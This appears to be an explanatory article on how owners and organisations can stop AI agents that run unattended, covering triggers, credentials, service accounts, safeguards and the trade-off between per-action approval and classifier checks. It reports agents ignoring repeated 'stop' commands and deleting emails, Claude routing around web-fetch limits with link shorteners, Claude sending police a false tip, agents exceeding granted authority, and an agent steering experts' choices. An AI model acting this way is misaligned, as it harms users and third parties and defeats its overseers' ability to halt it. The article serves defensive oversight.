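The June order shows that the government can already stop a model without any of these bills. But it relied on export controls, which determine who may receive a technology and are a roundabout way to deal with a product that may be unsafe for everyone. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* examined it, so outsiders couldn't check what would trigger another one. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent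 and fair process that Congress has set out in law.

Export controls cover some automatic activity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have to control access by autonomous agents and by any system that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. To comply, the company would have to know which of its agents call which models, including agents that nobody has prompted for months.

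The American proposals, as Roll Call and Hashim et al. describe them, are also about stopping models. An order to halt one model would not by itself prevent a platform from moving its customers' agents to another model, as Notion and Cosmic did in June.

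## Stopping an agent that nobody is prompting

Most owners can stop their own agent without help from a law or a government. It takes longer than closing an app because the agent's triggers, unfinished work and access to other systems are usually in different places, and removing one doesn't remove the others.

### Eight steps, in order

Credentials here are the passwords and access keys that let an agent into other systems.

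| Step | Reason for it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice that the agent is acting | Nobody stops an agent they believe to be idle | A customer or colleague is the first to mention the agent's work |
| 2. List its triggers | One agent can have a schedule, an event rule and a heartbeat | A run starts from a trigger that isn't on the list |
| 3. Disable them | Otherwise new runs start while somebody is ending the old ones | A trigger is active again the next day |
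| 4. Clear queued events | Events that arrived earlier can still start runs | The agent begins work on an old email |
| 5. End current runs and subagents | Disabling a trigger doesn't affect work already under way | New tool calls appear in the log |
| 6. Revoke credentials | This limits any run that the earlier steps missed | Another system still accepts the agent's key |
| 7. Repair what the agent did | Stopping it doesn't undo orders, messages or deletions | Somebody acts on a wrong order or message |
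| 8. Confirm that nothing starts at the next due time | A forgotten trigger may show no sign of itself until then | The usage record shows a new run |

This order suits an agent whose routine work nobody wants any more. If the agent is deleting files, somebody should end the run first and then go back to the list of triggers. Revoking credentials early also makes sense in an emergency, though it can leave a job half finished, such as a purchase the agent has made but not yet recorded.

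Listing the triggers can be hard. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, an automation is visible only to the person who created it, not to the project's administrators. It isn't stored in the project's files, so searching the code won't find it. Colleagues can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt and the log. An administrator might therefore see an agent start every night but have to ask around to find out who set it up. The alternative is to disable all automations for the project, including the useful ones.

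Cursor's guide *Automations* says that administrators can view and disable a team member's private automation. On the Enterprise plan, an audit log records who created, edited or disabled each shared automation, but it does not cover private ones.

The list should include anything that might restart the agent. Real Python's *Agents That Run Your Week*, the announcement of a programming course, has students build a small extra agent that detects when one of their other agents goes quiet. This is a sensible way to catch faults, but if somebody stops an agent on purpose, the extra agent will report a problem, and a helpful colleague may switch the stopped agent back on.

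Disabling a trigger is usually better than deleting it straight away. Deletion in Cursor is permanent, and whoever repairs the damage may need the old prompt and settings to work out what the agent was trying to do. Someone should also check queued events before clearing them, since some may be real orders that a person now has to handle. With the event inbox that Anthropic describes, the owner could mark old events as dealt with instead of erasing them.

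An agent that looks finished may run again. Cursor warns programmers that an automation can continue in later runs on the same agent, and that its programming interface doesn't show which run is the last. Cursor suggests checking for ten more minutes after the latest run ends, but says another run could still start after that.

Revoking credentials limits what an agent can do but doesn't necessarily stop it. When an outside tool server rejects a Cursor automation's credentials, the run continues without that server's tools. The agent may also look for another way to get access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviour in that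 report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. This is a good reason to end the runs before revoking their credentials, when there is time to do both.

The last step takes as long as the longest interval on the list. The owner can check an hourly trigger within about an hour, but a weekly one takes a week. Cursor's scheduled runs may start late, so a check at exactly nine o'clock could miss the nine o'clock run. The usage record or the bill is better evidence than the agent's messages, because many agents post nothing when they find nothing to report.

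### A weekend with nobody there

Suppose a purchasing manager leaves work at 18:00 on Friday and returns at 08:00 on Monday, 62 hours later. Her agent runs on another company's servers. A schedule starts it every hour to compare stock with sales and adjust orders, and a heartbeat starts it every half hour to check her email.

The schedule next starts the agent at 19:00 on Friday. By 08:00 on Monday it has started 62 runs, which at 15 tool calls each make 930 calls. The heartbeat has woken the agent 124 times. The table shows what would have happened if she had taken one more precaution, and then another, before leaving:

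| What she does by 18:00 on Friday | Scheduled runs | Their tool calls | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 930 | 124 |
| Closes the app | 62 | 930 | 124 |
| Also deletes the schedule | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Also revokes access to email and ordering | 0 | 0 | 124, but calls to those two systems fail |
| Also turns off the heartbeat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Closing the app doesn't stop the agent because neither trigger depends on it. Deleting the schedule removes what she probably thinks of as the agent's work, but the heartbeat keeps running. If she used OpenClaw, she would see an empty list because its task records omit heartbeats, and she might think she had finished. The heartbeat could even recreate the schedule if the agent has permission to create schedules and its checklist includes keeping orders up to date.

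Once she revokes the agent's access to email and ordering, it can no longer read her messages or change an order. It still runs 124 times, and her company pays for the computation. It also keeps any access she forgot to revoke, such as to a shared folder.

If she had instead revoked the credentials and left both triggers alone, all 62 runs and 124 heartbeats would still have started, and most would have failed. A colleague who noticed on Monday that the stock figures were out of date might then have renewed the password, and the agent would have started working again.

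Turning off the heartbeat reduces every number in the table to zero, but the table counts only new runs. The run that began at 18:00 may still be going when she leaves. If the agent also has an event inbox, emails that arrived on Friday afternoon may be waiting there.

If she does nothing until Monday, the repairs could take most of the morning. Reviewing 930 calls at ten seconds each takes 2 hours 35 minutes. If 12 of every 15 calls only read data and the log marks them as such, she can skip those and check the other 186 in about half an hour. She then has to phone the suppliers.

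### Telling an agent to stop

Typing "stop" may not work, because the message is just more text to the model. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher who had to run to her computer in February, had already tried typing it. The software developer Willison (2026) copied her 23 February post to his blog, with a description of her screenshot.

Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the conversation to save space, and Yue says her instruction got lost in the process.

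At 18:00 Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 18:01, told it again to stop at 18:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 18:03. It kept running commands, including one meant to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. In a later message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host", meaning the programs on the computer where it ran. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails.

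The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she objected. The software may have held her messages back until the current turn ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. Either way, ending the programs that ran the tool loop stopped the deletions and didn't require the model's cooperation.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. That is hard to reconcile with the rule having disappeared, but the agent may have found the earlier text again or simply agreed with her. A record of the exact text the model received would be much better evidence than its reply.

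The agent then saved a new rule in its memory against making bulk changes to email without approval. A saved rule is less likely to be lost than one given in a long conversation, but it is still only an instruction. If the email account had blocked the agent from deleting messages, losing the rule would hardly have mattered.

### Whose account the agent uses

An agent opens pull requests and changes files under an account, and the choice of account affects who pays, whose name appears on the work and who can switch the agent off. Cursor lets a team choose between the creator's account and a service account that belongs to the automation itself, while GitHub uses the creator's account.

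| | GitHub Copilot | Cursor, as the creator | Cursor, as a service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The creator | The creator | The team |
| Name on pull requests | The creator | The creator | "cursor" |
| Who can switch it off | The creator, or an administrator who disables all automations in the project | The creator or a team administrator | A team administrator |

Under GitHub's arrangement, someone other than the automation's creator has to approve what it proposes, because people can't approve their own pull requests. A pull request from a Cursor service account belongs to "cursor", so that rule presumably wouldn't stop the person who wrote the prompt from approving it. A team that wants someone else to review it would need a separate rule.

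Neither company explains in its guide to automations what happens when the creator leaves. Creating a GitHub automation requires permission to change the project, so its runs should fail once the employer withdraws that permission. If the employer forgets, the automation may keep running under the former employee's name, and none of their colleagues can see its settings.

In Cursor, an administrator can disable a departed colleague's private automation. Keeping it is harder, because only the creator can change who has access to it, and they must do so before an administrator can move it to a service account. This is best done before the creator's last day, so employers could ask people who are leaving for a list of their automations.

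An automation that runs under a service account doesn't depend on its creator's employment, so a weekly report the team relies on will continue if its creator resigns. However, the automation could also outlast everyone who knows what it is for. Archiving the service account stops the automation, but Cursor advises checking first that no automation still needs the account. Some older automations share an account, so archiving it would stop them all.

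### A false police tip that went unnoticed

Anthropic builds agents and keeps records of its tests, but it took more than two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it might have some and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length.

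| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the September date, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports the police statement that gives the date they heard. Most of the delay was therefore in detecting the tip, although nine days to report it is still a long time to leave a false statement in a murder file. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable".

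The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. But Anthropic had not set up the spam filter, and a more convincing lie might have got through and wasted a detective's time.

By late September, the test run was presumably long over, so only the repair remained. Only Anthropic could start it, because the police didn't know there was anything to correct. The evidence had been in the logs since July, but logs help only if a person or a program checks them soon enough for the answer to be useful.

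Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This is a strong precaution, but it makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers use the model.

### Controls to set in advance

Since people may take weeks to notice a problem, the most useful controls are ones that work before anybody notices.

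A schedule that expires unless somebody renews it will eventually stop a forgotten agent, but it does little to stop one that goes wrong over a weekend. If the manager's schedule expires 30 days after each renewal, and she is equally likely to have last renewed it at any time in the past 30 days, the chance that it expires during her 62 hours away is about 9%. With a 24-hour limit renewed as she leaves on Friday, the agent would stop after 24 runs and 360 calls, but she would have to renew the schedule every day. People also get used to renewing things without thinking. GitHub's list of settings that a creator chooses for an automation includes a name, a prompt, triggers, a model and tools, but no end date.

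**Limits on runs and spending.** A limit of 20 calls per run wouldn't affect the manager's agent, because each run makes only 15, but a limit on the total would. If a scheduled run costs ten cents and a heartbeat costs two, the agent spends 14 cents an hour. It would use up a weekend budget of $2 by nine on Saturday morning, after 14 scheduled runs and 210 calls. Real Python recommends a cap that stops the agent outright instead of asking for more money, since people tend to approve such requests. However, the agent may then stop on a busy day when the company needs it. Spending is also a poor measure of harm, because deleting a customer list might cost less than a cent.

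With narrow permissions, the manager's agent could draft changes to orders but not send them, so even 930 calls over a weekend couldn't do much damage. This protection works from the first run and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But somebody then has to send the orders, which is part of the work the manager wanted to hand over.

The software has to enforce the permissions, because agents don't reliably respect limits that exist only as instructions. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. At that rate, the agent would exceed its authority in about 12 of the manager's 62 runs, though routine stock checks may be too different from the tests for the rate to apply.

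A list of forbidden actions also omits any action its author didn't think of, as the Philadelphia case shows. It is safer to list what an agent may do and have the software block everything else.

GitHub's built-in protections are mostly narrow permissions. An automation can act in only one project, which must be private or internal. Its creator chooses its tools, so an agent that labels bug reports needn't be able to change code. By default, it ignores events from outsiders, which makes it harder for a stranger to slip it hidden instructions in a bug report. When an automation opens a pull request, the project's other automated workflows don't run on it until somebody with permission approves them, so one agent's proposal is less likely to set off further programs.

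The agent mainly takes up people's time, because its proposals pile up until somebody reviews them. A creator can also switch off the filter on events, and a busy reviewer can approve a proposal without reading it. More importantly, the protections do more to keep the code safe than to help anyone stop the agent. Old automations don't expire, and colleagues can't inspect their triggers.

An agent that needs the manager's consent to change an order would pause at its first change on Friday evening. But each of the 62 runs might raise its own question, and a manager who returns on Monday to 62 questions will be tempted to approve them all at once.

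Even careful people can be swayed by how an agent presents a choice. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had set to favour one option, chosen at random. The analysts went with the favoured option 86% of the time. Because that option was chosen at random, they can't simply have been recognising the better choice. When an agent asks "Shall I cancel the duplicate order?", a manager may accept that the order is a duplicate without checking.

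An alert that led somebody to stop the manager's agent just after nine on Saturday morning would prevent 47 of the 62 scheduled runs. The alert should go to one named person, because people who share an inbox can each assume that another will deal with it. That person has to be available at weekends, so the organisation must either pay for their time or rely on their goodwill.

Too many alerts also make it hard to pick out the serious ones. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, repeats an Anthropic engineer's complaint that minding agents is like minding small children, who may shout as loudly over a drink they can't open as over a bleeding finger.

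An alert is more dependable when the software has already stopped the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors models for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent stops even if nobody answers the alert. But the program checks for particular kinds of behaviour, and it might well miss a polite but invented message to the police.

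Regular reports apply the same idea with less effort. Real Python advises having an agent report even when it has found nothing, so that silence always means a fault. The reports also remind the owner that the agent exists, unless she gets used to deleting them unread.

### Should a person approve every action?

In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued against a rule requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It wrote that such a rule would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", in a sentence quoted on the website jc-aiwiki. Anthropic noted in the same study that Claude Code's default settings required this approval at the time.

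In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A classifier model now checks whether each tool call is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change.

The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply these four results:

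| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

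The testers in this study may have read less carefully than developers do at work, because they had no code or databases of their own to lose. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that alone is weak evidence of carelessness because most commands are harmless.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen them for different kinds of work.

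Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier, and customers who leave it running for hours are likely to use more of what Anthropic sells. Still, people who have to approve every request are poor at spotting the one that matters, and the gap in the experiment is so large that these doubts are unlikely to reverse it.

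Users do better with fewer, larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* recommends approving a plan in advance for this reason. This approach suits a task with a clear beginning and end, but a manager can't approve a plan on Friday for handling an email that arrives on Sunday.

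The usual reply to Anthropic is that if people don't approve each action, somebody has to monitor what the agent does. Monitoring takes attention too, and Anthropic's staff already have more agent output than they can read. It takes less effort than approval only if people check a small part of the work, and then they will miss things in the rest.

Anthropic's experiment measured only how well people judge a request in front of them. Requiring approval also makes an agent wait when nobody is there. If every change to an order needed the manager's approval, none would go through while the manager was away for the weekend, however carelessly the manager usually approved them. A classifier would probably let most of them through, because a mistaken order for 500 boxes looks much like a correct one.

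On the other hand, a classifier works equally well at any hour, and it might have stopped the deletions in Yue's inbox at the first command. Claude Code also goes back to asking a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An unattended agent that keeps trying dangerous things should therefore stop, because nobody is there to answer.

An agent that runs unattended works best with both kinds of check, where a classifier reviews the routine calls and a person decides on the few actions that would be hard to reverse. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. The manager's agent could count stock and draft orders all weekend while a classifier checks its calls, and she could spend ten minutes on Monday deciding which orders to send.
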